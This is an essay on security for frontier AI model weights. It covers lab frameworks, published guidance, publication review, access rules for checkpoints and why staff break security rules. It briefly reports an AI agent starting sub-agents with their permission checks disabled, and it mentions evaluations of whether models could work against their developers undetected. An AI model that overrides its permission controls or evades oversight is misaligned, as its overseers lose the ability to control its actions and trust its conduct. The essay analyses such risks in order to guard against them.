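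Outsiders may soon learn a little more about what happens inside OpenAI. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four independent assessors, who will get access to internal material such as checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working there for four months and will publish two reports. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Apollo will examine whether models could work against their developers without detection. Its published questions do not cover whether staff follow the rules for protecting weights.

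## Publication: shared guidance, public promises and conditions for publishing

Publication can keep up pressure on a lab between incidents, because staff, rivals and critics can still find a published text after memories of an incident have faded. It influences different people for different reasons. Security engineers copy guidance that other firms have published, executives have to answer for promises that outsiders can read, and researchers accept a condition when they must meet it to get something they want, such as a journal article. Labs also check what their own researchers publish, a security practice that has spread widely since 2019.

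### Guidance that saves other labs work

Published guidance spares a lab part of the work of deciding which controls it needs to protect its weights and in what order to build them. One example is the *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices from the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body. The Forum based it on what member firms had published and on discussions with their security experts. It recommends, among other things, that security-critical operations require two or more administrators to cooperate.

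Guidance of this kind mostly influences security engineers and the managers who approve their budgets. An engineer at a newer lab who proposes two-party authorisation can point out that the largest companies in the field recommend it, and the manager takes less of a risk by agreeing. In the Gordon-Loeb model, guidance raises α, the productivity of security spending. Suppose it doubles α in the invented example, from 0.01 to 0.02. The lab's optimal spending then falls from 216 million dollars to 174 million, and the probability that an attempt succeeds falls from 6.3 to 4.5 per cent. The lab therefore becomes safer without anyone having to argue for a bigger budget.

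Consensus guidance is of limited use to the strongest firms because they already do most of what it recommends. The Forum presents its brief as a baseline and a starting point, and warns that the recommendations may not suit every firm. The Forum took its material from the labs, so the overlap between the brief and the labs' controls does not show that the brief caused any lab to adopt them.

The SL5 Task Force is aiming for security well above current practice. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project's official page, about 50 people take part, including decision-makers and security engineers from AI labs, data centre operators, chip suppliers and national security officials. They want US labs to be able to switch on SL5 within three to six months of choosing to. On the present path, though, SL5 will probably arrive after AI systems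 have begun to automate AI research, according to the page.

The Task Force's first draft standard concentrates on what takes years to put in place, such as buildings, hardware and organisational skills, so that labs still have the option of SL5 in 2028 or 2029. Some of the requirements approximate abilities that only governments have today. A company can use the draft to see which of this year's cheaper decisions, such as a building's layout, would rule out SL5 later, but the draft can't make it spend tens of billions of dollars on secure data centres. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had looked at which of its systems would take longest to change for work on isolated networks. This is the same approach, whether or not the Task Force prompted it. Lab engineers who help to write a standard may also argue for it at work, as DiMaggio and Powell's account of professional norms would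 predict, but their participation doesn't oblige their employers to build anything.

Government bodies publish guidance too. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, compares data centres built for AI with older supercomputing sites and looks for gaps in their security. The draft was open for public comment until late September. NIST can describe a gap without the labs' agreement, which an industry association more or less needs.

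### Promises that outsiders can quote back

A frontier safety framework is a published document in which a developer states which safeguards it will apply at which level of model capability. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve published frameworks, eleven of which include some commitment to secure model weights.

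Such a promise puts pressure mainly on executives, because customers, journalists, regulators and their own staff can quote it back to them. Anthropic describes its public goals as a "forcing function". Security work needs many departments to cooperate, often against immediate commercial priorities, and the person coordinating them can cite a public date when asking for their help. The company's main example is its ASL-3 protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says Anthropic began the upgrade before any existing model required it, because it expected that a coming one might. This is the company's own account of its motives, and a wish to protect a valuable product would also have been a reason to upgrade.

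The companies' promises about weights vary a great deal. The table uses Anthropic's July 2026 policy and, for the other four companies, the versions in METR's December 2025 comparison. Those four may have revised their policies since.

| Framework | Promise about the security of weights | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, and report changes | SL4 is a recommendation to the whole industry, not a company commitment |
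| OpenAI, version 2 | Detailed controls and independent security audits for models of "High" capability | The controls for "Critical" capability, the next threshold |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | A security level for each capability threshold, from roughly SL2 to SL4 | The levels are recommendations |
| Meta | At the critical threshold, stop development and limit access to a small group of experts | Protection against theft goes only as far as is feasible and commercially practicable |
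| xAI, August 2025 | A statement that it has "appropriate information security standards" | What those standards are |

METR counts xAI's framework among the eleven that cover weight security. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) gave the same text zero for security in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, because they scored how much a framework commits its company to do. Their study is the most detailed of its kind and was done for SaferAI, a research organisation that rates companies' risk management. They applied 65 weighted criteria to twelve frameworks and published the quotation and reasoning behind each of the 780 judgements. Scores run from 0 for no mention of a practice to 100 for an exemplary commitment, and "we may consider" earns less than "we will". One researcher scored the sections on risks and safeguards, another scored governance, and two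 more reviewed everything for consistency.

Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Most companies could have promised far more by copying their peers, since matching the best commitment on every criterion would have earned 54 per cent. On security measures alone, Amazon scored highest with 74 per cent, followed by Microsoft with 49. Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 40 per cent, Meta scored 10, and xAI and the South Korean company Naver scored zero. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described any substantial outside check that their security meets the required level, and each scored 25 per cent for it.

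Amazon, which leads in these scores, spends nearly three pages of its framework on security and names the encryption standards it uses. That may well reflect good practice at a company that sells cloud services, but the study didn't test whether anybody could steal Amazon's weights. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with strong practices would score badly if its document was thin, and that a good document would earn a high score even if the firm's practices were poor. They also point out that developers further from the frontier can make ambitious promises more easily, since they may never have to keep them. The study takes its criteria from a risk-management model based on industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which sets a deliberately high bar. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

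Publishing scores might shame companies into improving. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, but their own study offers little support so far. Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and both weakened some commitments. In February 2025, xAI promised outside testing of its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give outside testers some material. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three councils responsible for oversight with "appropriate governance function". Neither company gave clear reasons. Six companies that signed in Seoul, including Mistral and Zhipu, had published no framework.

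A promise has to be precise for anyone to show that a company broke it. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of model tests three days after its three-month deadline. It said the delay had improved the tests, and it extended the interval to six months. Nobody could show a similar breach of xAI's promise of "appropriate" standards. A precise promise is therefore riskier for the company that makes it, especially where a law, such as California's, lets the state fine a developer for violating its own framework.

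### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions since September 2023, and the company logs the changes. Two of them matter most for weight security.

The first is the May 2025 footnote that removed all sophisticated insiders from the scope of ASL-3. Anthropic called the change a minor revision, and later that month announced that it had reached the standard. A public deadline puts pressure on a company, which it can relieve by doing the work or by changing the wording of the standard. The exclusion may also be wider than it looks, because an outside attacker who takes over an excluded employee's account has much the same access as the employee. In Anthropic's defence, two-party authorisation and egress limits hinder insiders even if they are outside the standard's scope.

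The February 2026 rewrite was far more drastic. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research group GovAI, the company had promised to pause if it could not put adequate measures in place before a model reached the next level. The new policy drops that unconditional promise and separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

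Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the reason. If one careful developer pauses while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and ability to do safety research. Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has clear evidence of a significant lead, and some of its other commitments apply only if competitors take comparable precautions.

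The argument is weaker for weight security than for pausing, and whether it holds depends on how similar the leading models are. If several labs have equally good models, a thief can take the least protected one, so extra security at a single lab achieves little for the world. If one lab is clearly ahead, its own security determines whether a thief gets the best model. Anthropic's exception for a significant lead fits this reasoning. Its commitments that depend on competitors' precautions are harder to use, because no lab can see how secure another one is. A lab would have trouble proving its security to a rival without an inspector they both trusted.

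Critics objected mainly to how much the company now leaves to its own judgement. thezvi complained that Anthropic both promises to make a good argument for safety and decides what counts as one, which leaves almost no meaningful commitment about releasing models. He did not object in principle to publishing goals alongside firm commitments. Stelling and colleagues still score the old policy in the 2026 revision of their study, but they credit Anthropic with explaining the change at length, which xAI and Google DeepMind had not done for their own changes. The old promise was also less firm than it seemed, because version 2.2 already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without them.

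Anthropic now commits either to keep safeguards as its Risk Reports describe them or to report noteworthy departures, generally in a later report. This may do more for daily practice than the old commitment to pause did, because a promise to pause before some future catastrophe doesn't require engineers to do anything now. Under the new commitment, if a team relaxed the egress limits for a launch, somebody would have to consider whether to report it.

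The published security goals have a mixed record. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the superseded versions, so readers can compare what the company planned with what it did. In February the company set a deadline of 1 April for launching research projects on extreme security, and it launched two. One was the prototype of an isolated research environment, with a first phase due on 15 May. Anthropic moved that date to 30 September so that staff could first work on a broad list of ordinary improvements. The other project checks that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights, which would expose an attacker who had secretly altered the model. To build it, the company began signing all its internal model traffic, which means marking it so that later tampering can be detected. The company has already found one harmless fault through the signing.

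As another goal, Anthropic promised to check a sample of the data and rewards it uses in later training against its published principles for the model. It ran the check, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely. The decision may be sensible, but it shows that a public goal can start a practice without making it last, particularly when the practice never finds anything, which is often true of good safeguards against rare events.

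### Registration as the price of publication

Medical journals have used publication more forcefully, by setting a condition for it. Drug companies could once run several trials and publish only the favourable ones, because outsiders didn't know the others existed. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that its journals would refuse trials that were missing from a public register. From July 2005, new trials had to register before enrolling their first patient. Trials already under way had until 13 September that year.

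Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, counted the entries in the largest register before and after the journals' deadline. The number rose by 73 per cent in five months, from 13,153 in May to 22,714 in October. A US law of 1997 already required registration for many trials of treatments for serious diseases, and New York State had added pressure in 2004 by suing GlaxoSmithKline over unpublished trials of an antidepressant. But the timing of the rise makes the journals' deadline the most likely cause. Many of the new entries were incomplete. Of the 2,670 studies that companies registered between the two counts, 24 per cent had nothing in the field for the main outcome.

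The later duty to report results worked less well. US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results within a year of completion. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Only 41 per cent had reported on time, and 64 per cent had reported at all. The regulator could impose fines of more than $10,000 a day but had not yet imposed any.

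The comparison is rough because the two duties differ in more than their enforcement. Registering a trial takes much less effort than preparing its results. The timing probably matters most. Researchers have to register before they can publish, and an editor can check the registration number in a minute, but results fall due after the trial is over and the staff have moved on. The journals also acted together. A journal that adopted a strict rule alone would have lost good papers to its competitors, and Anthropic describes the same problem for a lab that pauses alone.

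### A gate for labs that publish little

Frontier labs don't depend on journals, and a conference that rejected their papers for poor security might only strengthen their managers' preference for secrecy. A lab could instead attach a security condition to the computing power its researchers need or the release date its product teams need.

Release is the more familiar point for a sign-off. Nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development. Stelling and colleagues found that ten of the twelve explain reasonably well how the company decides whether to go ahead. But a sign-off at release comes late for preventing theft, because the weights exist from the first checkpoint and a lab may use a model internally for months before selling it. The pressure to approve is also greatest just before a launch.

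A condition on computing power would apply earlier. As with trial registration, the team would have to complete a short record before the scheduling system assigned processors to a large training run. The record would state where the run's checkpoints will go, who may open them, when the team will delete old copies and who has approved any exceptions. Teams in a hurry will enter stock phrases, much as researchers left fields blank in the medical register, unless software can compare the entries with the real storage and access lists. Small experiments would need an exemption, or researchers would spend too much time on forms and look for ways around them.

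Someone also has to be able to refuse. A journal editor loses little by turning down any one trial, but a chief executive who signs off on a launch usually needs it to go ahead. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each Risk Report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' systems pose anyway. Anthropic is unusual in having such an officer, and the median score for an equivalent post in the SaferAI study was zero. An outside gatekeeper would be more independent. Cloud companies could demand a security record before renting out a large cluster, though they would have to act together, as the journals did, to avoid losing the business. But several of them invest in labs or build competing models, so they have interests of their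 own. This argument is inferred from medicine, and a lab could test it fairly easily by counting how many runs the condition delayed and how many exceptions the lab granted.

### From GPT-2 to papers that never appear

Reviewing research before publication is already a common security practice at AI labs. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model for spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two Brown University graduates had built and published their own copy, using roughly $50,000 worth of computing. Some researchers called the delay a publicity stunt, and others complained that they could not check OpenAI's claims.

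The delay made little difference to who could eventually use GPT-2, but it set a precedent for labs to withhold results for safety reasons. OpenAI published the design of GPT-3 in 2020 but did not release the weights. In 2023 it left the model's size, architecture, training data and training method out of its GPT-4 technical report, citing both competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on accounts from seven current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI.

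Publication review took hold faster than most of the security measures that RAND was urging in 2024, probably because labs had more incentive to adopt it. A company loses little by withholding a method and keeps a valuable secret from its rivals, so it has both commercial and security reasons to withhold it. Most controls on weights, by contrast, slow down the company's own work. The spread of publication review is therefore weak evidence of how readily labs will adopt a practice that only protects outsiders.

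Withholding new methods from publication does improve security, but the size of the benefit is hard to estimate. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer who learned every new method six months late would need about 1.7 times as much computing to keep up. In practice, the delay often ends early because someone else finds the method. OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method with comparable results.

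Review also catches only what people write up. The experts RAND consulted thought that every class of attacker, including amateurs, could exploit human weaknesses such as an employee's careless conversation or conference talk. Technical barriers can't prevent these disclosures. RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means that each person knows only the part of the work they need. At the two highest of RAND's five levels for protecting know-how, this could include restricting researchers' travel and communications. RAND expects protecting know-how to conflict with productivity more sharply than protecting weights does.

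Secrecy hinders science because outsiders can't reproduce a result or find its errors without the method, and academics repeat work that a lab has already done. One DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that they could not imagine the company publishing its papers on the transformer today. That design, which Google researchers published in 2017, underlies nearly all current language models, including those of Google's competitors. Review can also suppress awkward findings. One current employee told the newspaper that DeepMind had held back work that compared its Gemini model unfavourably with GPT-4. If a security review can also block an embarrassing paper, researchers have good reason to distrust it, and a rule that staff distrust is unlikely to become a norm they enforce on one another. If separate reviewers handled security and commercial interests, and each gave a written reason,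 an author would at least know which one had stopped the paper.

### Does publishing security details help attackers?

Labs are equally cautious about describing their own defences. A full description of a lab's network would save an attacker weeks of reconnaissance, and a list of known gaps would save more. Anthropic gives this as one reason for redacting parts of its public roadmap.

The objection is sound for only some details. A long-standing principle in cryptography holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Much of what outsiders want to know could be published under that principle. An attacker gains very little from learning that two people must approve access to the weights, since he would discover it on his first attempt. Some disclosures may even deter him. In 2024 Anthropic said it planned to plant fake model weights as bait,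 and a thief who has read this can't be sure that a file he finds is real. But disclosing the location of the fakes, the alarm thresholds or any weakness the company has not yet fixed would help an attacker.

Secrecy also protects less than it appears to. Anthropic gives the unredacted roadmap to every full-time employee, so a spy service with one source on the staff could read it. Redaction reliably keeps out only amateurs, journalists, customers and researchers. Companies are often vague about details that would not help an attacker. xAI, for example, does not specify which class of attacker it means to stop or who may grant an exception.

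Trusted reviewers can read sensitive material on the public's behalf. Anthropic's policy requires it to disclose the existence of each redaction in a Risk Report and to aim to give a brief reason. In some cases it must also show outside reviewers an almost unredacted version, and they then say publicly whether the redactions were justified. This review is automatically required only when the company judges that a model has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and that the redactions are significant. Otherwise, it is required only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it.

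## Written rules: from a policy to controls that staff can follow

Labs write their public security promises for outsiders. A researcher who needs to open a checkpoint has narrower questions, such as whether the promises cover a partly trained model, who can approve the request, and what happens if that person is away. If no written rule answers these questions, the researcher will have to decide, and will probably choose whatever gets the work done soonest.

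### What a usable rule contains

RAND, in one of its catalogues of AI controls, advises developers to encrypt model weights and restrict access to authorised personnel. The advice is sound, but staff can't follow it until they know who grants access, to which files and for how long. To make it usable, a lab has to specify the asset, the attacker, the control, the person responsible for it, the evidence that it works and the procedure for exceptions.

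Unless a lab first identifies the attacker it wants to stop, it may install a good control against the wrong person. For example, encrypting stored weights protects them from someone who steals a disk, but not from an employee whose account can decrypt them.

Most US security teams base their controls on Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of hundreds of security controls from the standards agency NIST. The catalogue has to suit a tax office as well as a weapons laboratory, so many of its controls contain blanks. For example, the control on dual authorisation requires two people's approval for certain actions, but each organisation has to list those actions itself. If it copies the control into its policy without the list, staff won't know which actions need two people's approval.

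An overlay is a document that fills in such blanks and adds guidance for one kind of system. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the SL5 Task Force's draft standard, is an overlay, partly so that a lab that already uses the catalogue can see what SL5 adds.

| Control in NIST's catalogue | What the organisation must decide | Answer in the SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
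| Dual authorisation | Which actions need two people | The lab decides, with emphasis on protected models and their encryption keys; for operations on weights, one of the two must hold the highest internal clearance |
| Authorised software | Which programs may run, and how often to review the list | Near the weights, only code that the lab has tested and signed; no review interval |
| Unescorted access | Who may enter a secure area without an escort | Only holders of the highest clearance, and always in pairs |
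| Device authentication | Which devices must prove their identity | The AI processors that handle the weights |

Even at SL5, the lab itself must still list the actions that need two people and choose how often to review its approved software.

Official guidance sometimes even specifies a number. NIST's catalogue includes a control that automatically disables temporary and emergency accounts after a set period. *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* reproduces the version for US defence contractors, which sets a maximum of 72 hours, a limit that an administrator can enter directly into software.

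The US government took years to get from a general order on insider threats to specific controls. A 2011 executive order required agencies to set up insider threat programmes, and minimum standards issued in 2012 required them to monitor what users did on classified networks. *Insider Threat Overlays* (2019), from ODNI, the office that coordinates US intelligence agencies, sets out the individual controls for such a programme.

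### One rule in full: reading a frontier checkpoint

The rule below is an example with invented time limits. It covers every saved copy of a frontier model's weights, including partly trained, compressed and fine-tuned copies. It guards against attacks by an employee acting alone or by anyone who has taken over an employee's account. The head of training infrastructure is responsible for the rule.

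1. Nobody has standing permission to read a checkpoint. Training and customer-service systems read weights through accounts that no person can log in to.
2. Staff may request access only if their position is on a list of those that need the raw weights, such as interpretability research (the study of a model's inner workings). Everyone else uses an interface that returns the model's answers.
3. Each request names one checkpoint, one purpose, one approved machine and an end time no more than five working days away.
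4. The checkpoint's custodian and a trained approver from another team must both agree. Neither may report to the requester.
5. An AI agent needs its own grant, cannot pass that grant to another agent and cannot approve requests.
6. The system logs the requester, approvers, purpose, checkpoint, machine, times and amount of data read. If logging stops, access stops.
7. Access lapses at the end time, or at once if the person changes teams or leaves. An extension needs a new request.
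8. In an emergency, the engineer and the security officer on call can together open access for four hours. The owner reviews the case on the next working day.

Some of these clauses address failures that labs have already had. Clause 5 would have applied to the agent at Anthropic that started sub-agents with their permission checks switched off. Clause 6 addresses a flaw like the one in Anthropic's human-feedback traffic, where a single setting disabled both the safeguard and its log. Clause 8 exists because waiting for a second person can be dangerous when safety requires an immediate response, as NIST acknowledges in its guidance on dual authorisation. NIST also suggests rotating approvers to make collusion harder.

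Clause 2 does the most to keep the rule workable. If 300 researchers each made two requests a week, and each request took ten minutes of approvers' time, approvals would take 100 hours a week, or two and a half full-time jobs. Busy approvers would soon approve requests without reading them. If only 20 people needed the raw weights, approvals would take less than seven hours a week.

To check that the rule works, its owner can compare the access log with the list of grants each week, which should find no reads without a grant. The security team could also test the approvers by occasionally submitting a request that an attentive approver ought to refuse and counting how many are approved. A low refusal rate alone doesn't show whether approvers are attentive, because honest staff mostly make reasonable requests.

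The rule doesn't stop an approved reader from misusing an approved session, so labs also cap how much data can leave. Clause 4 fails if the custodian and the approver collude in a theft. The logs are also sensitive, particularly if an insider threat team combines them with personnel records. NIST notes that signs of disgruntlement, such as conflict with colleagues, often precede some insider crimes. It also warns that using personnel records raises serious privacy concerns, and advises involving lawyers.

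### RAND's 262 controls and NIST's unfinished overlays

A lab needs many rules like this one. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (25 August 2026) contains 262 controls, adapted from NIST's catalogue, to protect weights against organised cybercriminals and insiders. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND rates as highly feasible. RAND designed them so that a lab could introduce them in stages over six to twelve months.

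Even at the slower pace, a lab starting from nothing would have to complete about five controls a week. Frontier labs already have many of them, but every control needs an owner, evidence and a procedure for exceptions, and those may take longer than installing the software. RAND's timetable is a design goal, not a record of how long a lab took. A lab that started on the day of publication and kept to the timetable would finish between February and August 2027. Anthropic's deadline for its list of security improvements, July 2027, falls in the same period.

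The 262 numbered controls also let a customer, insurer or board member ask a lab which ones it lacks. Under the levels RAND set out in 2024, a lab could claim to be "roughly SL3" and no one could say what was missing. Despite RAND's earlier warning, a list of controls this specific could easily become the basis of a compliance regime.

NIST is writing overlays for AI too, but more slowly. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and hoped to issue the first public draft early in the fiscal year that began that October. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline for discussion, which covers predictive AI (systems that forecast or classify). When NIST last updated the project's page in October 2026, the outline was still the newest document there. The page is titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* because an executive order of 29 September told federal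 agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

NIST plans voluntary overlays for five uses. Four concern organisations that use or adapt AI systems, and the fifth, for developers, matters most to frontier labs. NIST (2025) also hopes to link the catalogue to its separate guidance for AI developers, if it has the resources. For now, a lab that wants ready-made controls for weights has to rely on RAND's set or the SL5 draft, neither of which has a government agency's authority.

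### Prescriptive and outcome-based rules

The worked rule is mostly prescriptive, because it specifies what staff and software must do. An outcome-based rule would state only the result, for example that no single employee can remove a frontier model's weights, and let the lab decide how to achieve it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studies seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It also describes a third type, risk-informed requirements, which vary with the danger.

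Prescriptive rules are quick to learn and check. A new employee can learn a five-day limit in seconds, and an auditor can check it by sorting a table. A fixed limit is also harder to argue with, which helps a junior security engineer who has to refuse a senior researcher. But the limit reflects the attacks and working methods its author had in mind, so it can become outdated. The clause on AI agents would have puzzled most readers in 2022, and some of today's clauses will probably look dated once agents do most of the work on a training cluster.

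A rule that specifies an outcome stays useful longer than one that prescribes a specific control, and it allows a cheaper or stronger solution. But compliance is hard to prove, because the lack of a known theft is weak evidence of security and the lab has to pay skilled people to attempt one.

Critics of prescriptive rules worry most about box-ticking, where staff satisfy the wording and lose sight of the danger. The US retailer Target was certified in September 2013 as complying with the payment card industry's detailed security standard. Within about three months, intruders had stolen some 40 million customers' card numbers. *The Relative Effectiveness of widely used Risk Controls*, a study hosted by Oxford University's computer science department, attributes the risk that can remain after an organisation adopts a control either to the control's weakness against a particular attack or to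 the way the organisation put it in place. A checklist that records only whether a control exists will miss both problems.

Mitch and colleagues suggest a hybrid of all three types for a government regime covering high-risk AI developers. They expect an industry-run scheme to use prescriptive controls, with some flexibility in how firms carry them out. They warn that strict requirements can burden small firms and slow innovation, and recommend matching requirements to a developer's risk and capacity.

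For weights, a lab can sensibly prescribe the everyday steps and test whether they work. Staff follow the written access rule, while a separate team tries to get a dummy checkpoint out by any route it can find. If the team succeeds even though staff followed the rule, the lab changes the rule. Prescribed steps work less well for know-how, which is not kept in any one place. RAND calls its framework for protecting algorithmic insights "descriptive rather than prescriptive", and its five levels help a lab assess its protection but do not list controls to install.

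### How biologists made written rules stick

Molecular biologists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some feared that a modified bacterium might escape and spread disease. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. The following February about 140 people, most of them researchers, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume.

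They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each type of experiment. Laboratories would use physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and biological ones, such as weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned this principle into detailed guidelines. The guidelines set out four levels of physical containment, assigned types of experiment to them, and banned a few types, including the deliberate release of modified organisms.

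Several things helped the guidelines last. Researchers had shaped them and understood the reasons for them. Compliance was a condition of NIH money, on which most academic biologists depended. Each institution also had to set up a biosafety committee, so scientists could take questions to someone nearby who knew their laboratory. From 1978 the committees had to include members from outside the institution. NIH also kept revising the rules, relaxing or dropping many requirements as experience suggested that most of the work was less dangerous than people had feared. This probably preserved respect for the requirements that remained.

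The funding condition was enforced. In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave two patients abroad an experimental recombinant DNA treatment without the required approval. He lost research grants and resigned as head of his department.

The NIH could not enforce the guidelines in the same way on companies that took none of its money. Congress considered several bills to extend them to industry but passed none, so private firms mostly complied voluntarily. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance that closed this gap within the city. The American guidelines also did not restrain the Soviet Union, which used the new techniques in a secret weapons programme. Even where the guidelines applied, some local committees rarely or never met, according to the Sunshine Project, a campaign group that asked several hundred of them for their minutes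 in 2004.

AI labs could copy the local committee fairly easily. A small group of researchers and security staff could classify new kinds of checkpoint, answer questions within a day and propose changes to the rule. The funding condition is harder to reproduce, because a frontier lab funds its own research and the executives who could withhold the money want the results. Frontier labs are in roughly the same position as the biotechnology firms that NIH's funding condition did not cover. Security rules also have to work against thieves, and most of the harm from a theft may fall on strangers, whereas the biologists were trying to prevent accidents that threatened themselves and their neighbours.

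### Why staff break rules they accept

Most employees who break security rules are not trying to harm anyone. In a 2022 article for *Harvard Business Review*, Clay Posey and Mindy Shoss described a study in which more than 330 remote workers reported their stress and compliance over ten working days. Of these workers, 67 per cent broke a security policy at least once, and on average they failed to comply in about one task in 20. When they broke a rule knowingly, 85 per cent of the reasons they gave were about doing their own work, getting something they needed or helping a colleague. Only 3 per cent of the breaches involved a wish to do harm. People were also more likely to break rules knowingly on days when they felt more stressed.

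If a lab's staff carried out 1,000 tasks a week involving weights and failed at the same rate of one task in 20, there would be 50 breaches a week. The real rate could be much lower, since AI researchers may take more care with weights than office workers do with ordinary files, and the tools block some mistakes.

The wording and volume of rules also matter. For *Understanding Employee Responses to Stressful Information Security Requirements* (2014), John D'Arcy, Tejaswini Herath and Mindy Shoss surveyed 539 employees about stress from security requirements that add too much work, are hard to understand or keep changing. Employees under more of this stress were more inclined to rationalise breaking the rules, and those who rationalised were more willing to break them. A lab that introduces dozens of controls in a few months risks creating all three kinds of stress at once, even if each control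 is reasonable.

In *Neutralization* (2010), Mikko Siponen and Anthony Vance studied employees' excuses for violating security policies, using a criminological theory of how young offenders justify their acts. Employees who accepted excuses such as "nobody gets hurt" or "I had no choice" were more likely to say they would violate a policy. AI researchers can easily make both excuses, because copying a checkpoint to a faster machine leaves the original intact and a launch date can make almost any shortcut feel necessary.

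The broadest review is *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2019) by Alec Cram, John D'Arcy and Jeffrey Proudfoot. It combined the results of 95 empirical papers and sorted 401 possible influences on compliance into 17 categories. Among the strongest predictors were employees' attitudes to complying, their personal ethics and their beliefs about what colleagues and managers expected. This supports the idea that a rule works best when it has become a norm. But much of this research relies on what people say they do or intend to do. People who want to look conscientious may give flattering answers about both their attitudes and their compliance, which makes the two seem more closely related than they are. A correlation also cannot show whether good attitudes produce compliance or result from the habit of complying.

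Iacovos Kirlappos, Simon Parkin and Angela Sasse analysed 118 interviews at a large multinational company for *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (2014). They found that some employees cared about security but could not work under the official rules, so these employees invented their own precautions. Surveys tend to miss this behaviour. A team at an AI lab might, for example, keep checkpoints in an unapproved folder but protect it with a good password. Punishing the team would teach others to hide such folders. The lab might improve its approved storage by asking the team why it didn't suit them.

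### How exceptions hollow out a rule

A rule with no exceptions pushes people into private workarounds, so a lab needs an approved way to make exceptions. These tend to accumulate because nobody has a reason to withdraw them once they are no longer needed. Suppose a lab grants five exceptions a month to its rule on checkpoints. After a year, 60 are open if none expire, but only about five are open if each lasts a month.

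The difference is large even when each exception is fairly safe. If each open exception has an independent 1 per cent chance per year of giving a thief a way in (again, an illustrative figure), the chance that at least one will do so in a year is 45 per cent with 60 open throughout and 5 per cent with five.

Exceptions also change what people regard as normal. After finding damage to seals in the space shuttle's boosters, NASA imposed a formal constraint on launches in 1985, but the manager responsible waived it for each subsequent flight. Every safe return made the next waiver look more reasonable, until a seal failed in January 1986 and destroyed the *Challenger*, killing its crew of seven. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. She found that the managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures, which makes the case more worrying for AI labs than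 if individual recklessness had been to blame. A lab that waives its access rule before several launches and sees no theft could likewise wrongly conclude that the waivers are safe.

Influential teams probably get exceptions most easily, and they often work on the most valuable models. A junior researcher who waits two days for approval while an influential team has permanent access learns that the rule applies only to people without influence.

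The exception procedure therefore needs as much care as the rule. Each exception should have an end date, a substitute safeguard and an approver who doesn't share the team's deadline. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to record which controls they considered and the reasons for their choices. It allows developers to leave sensitive details out of public documents, especially if auditors can see those details. A lab that kept similar records of its exceptions could count them by team and by reason.

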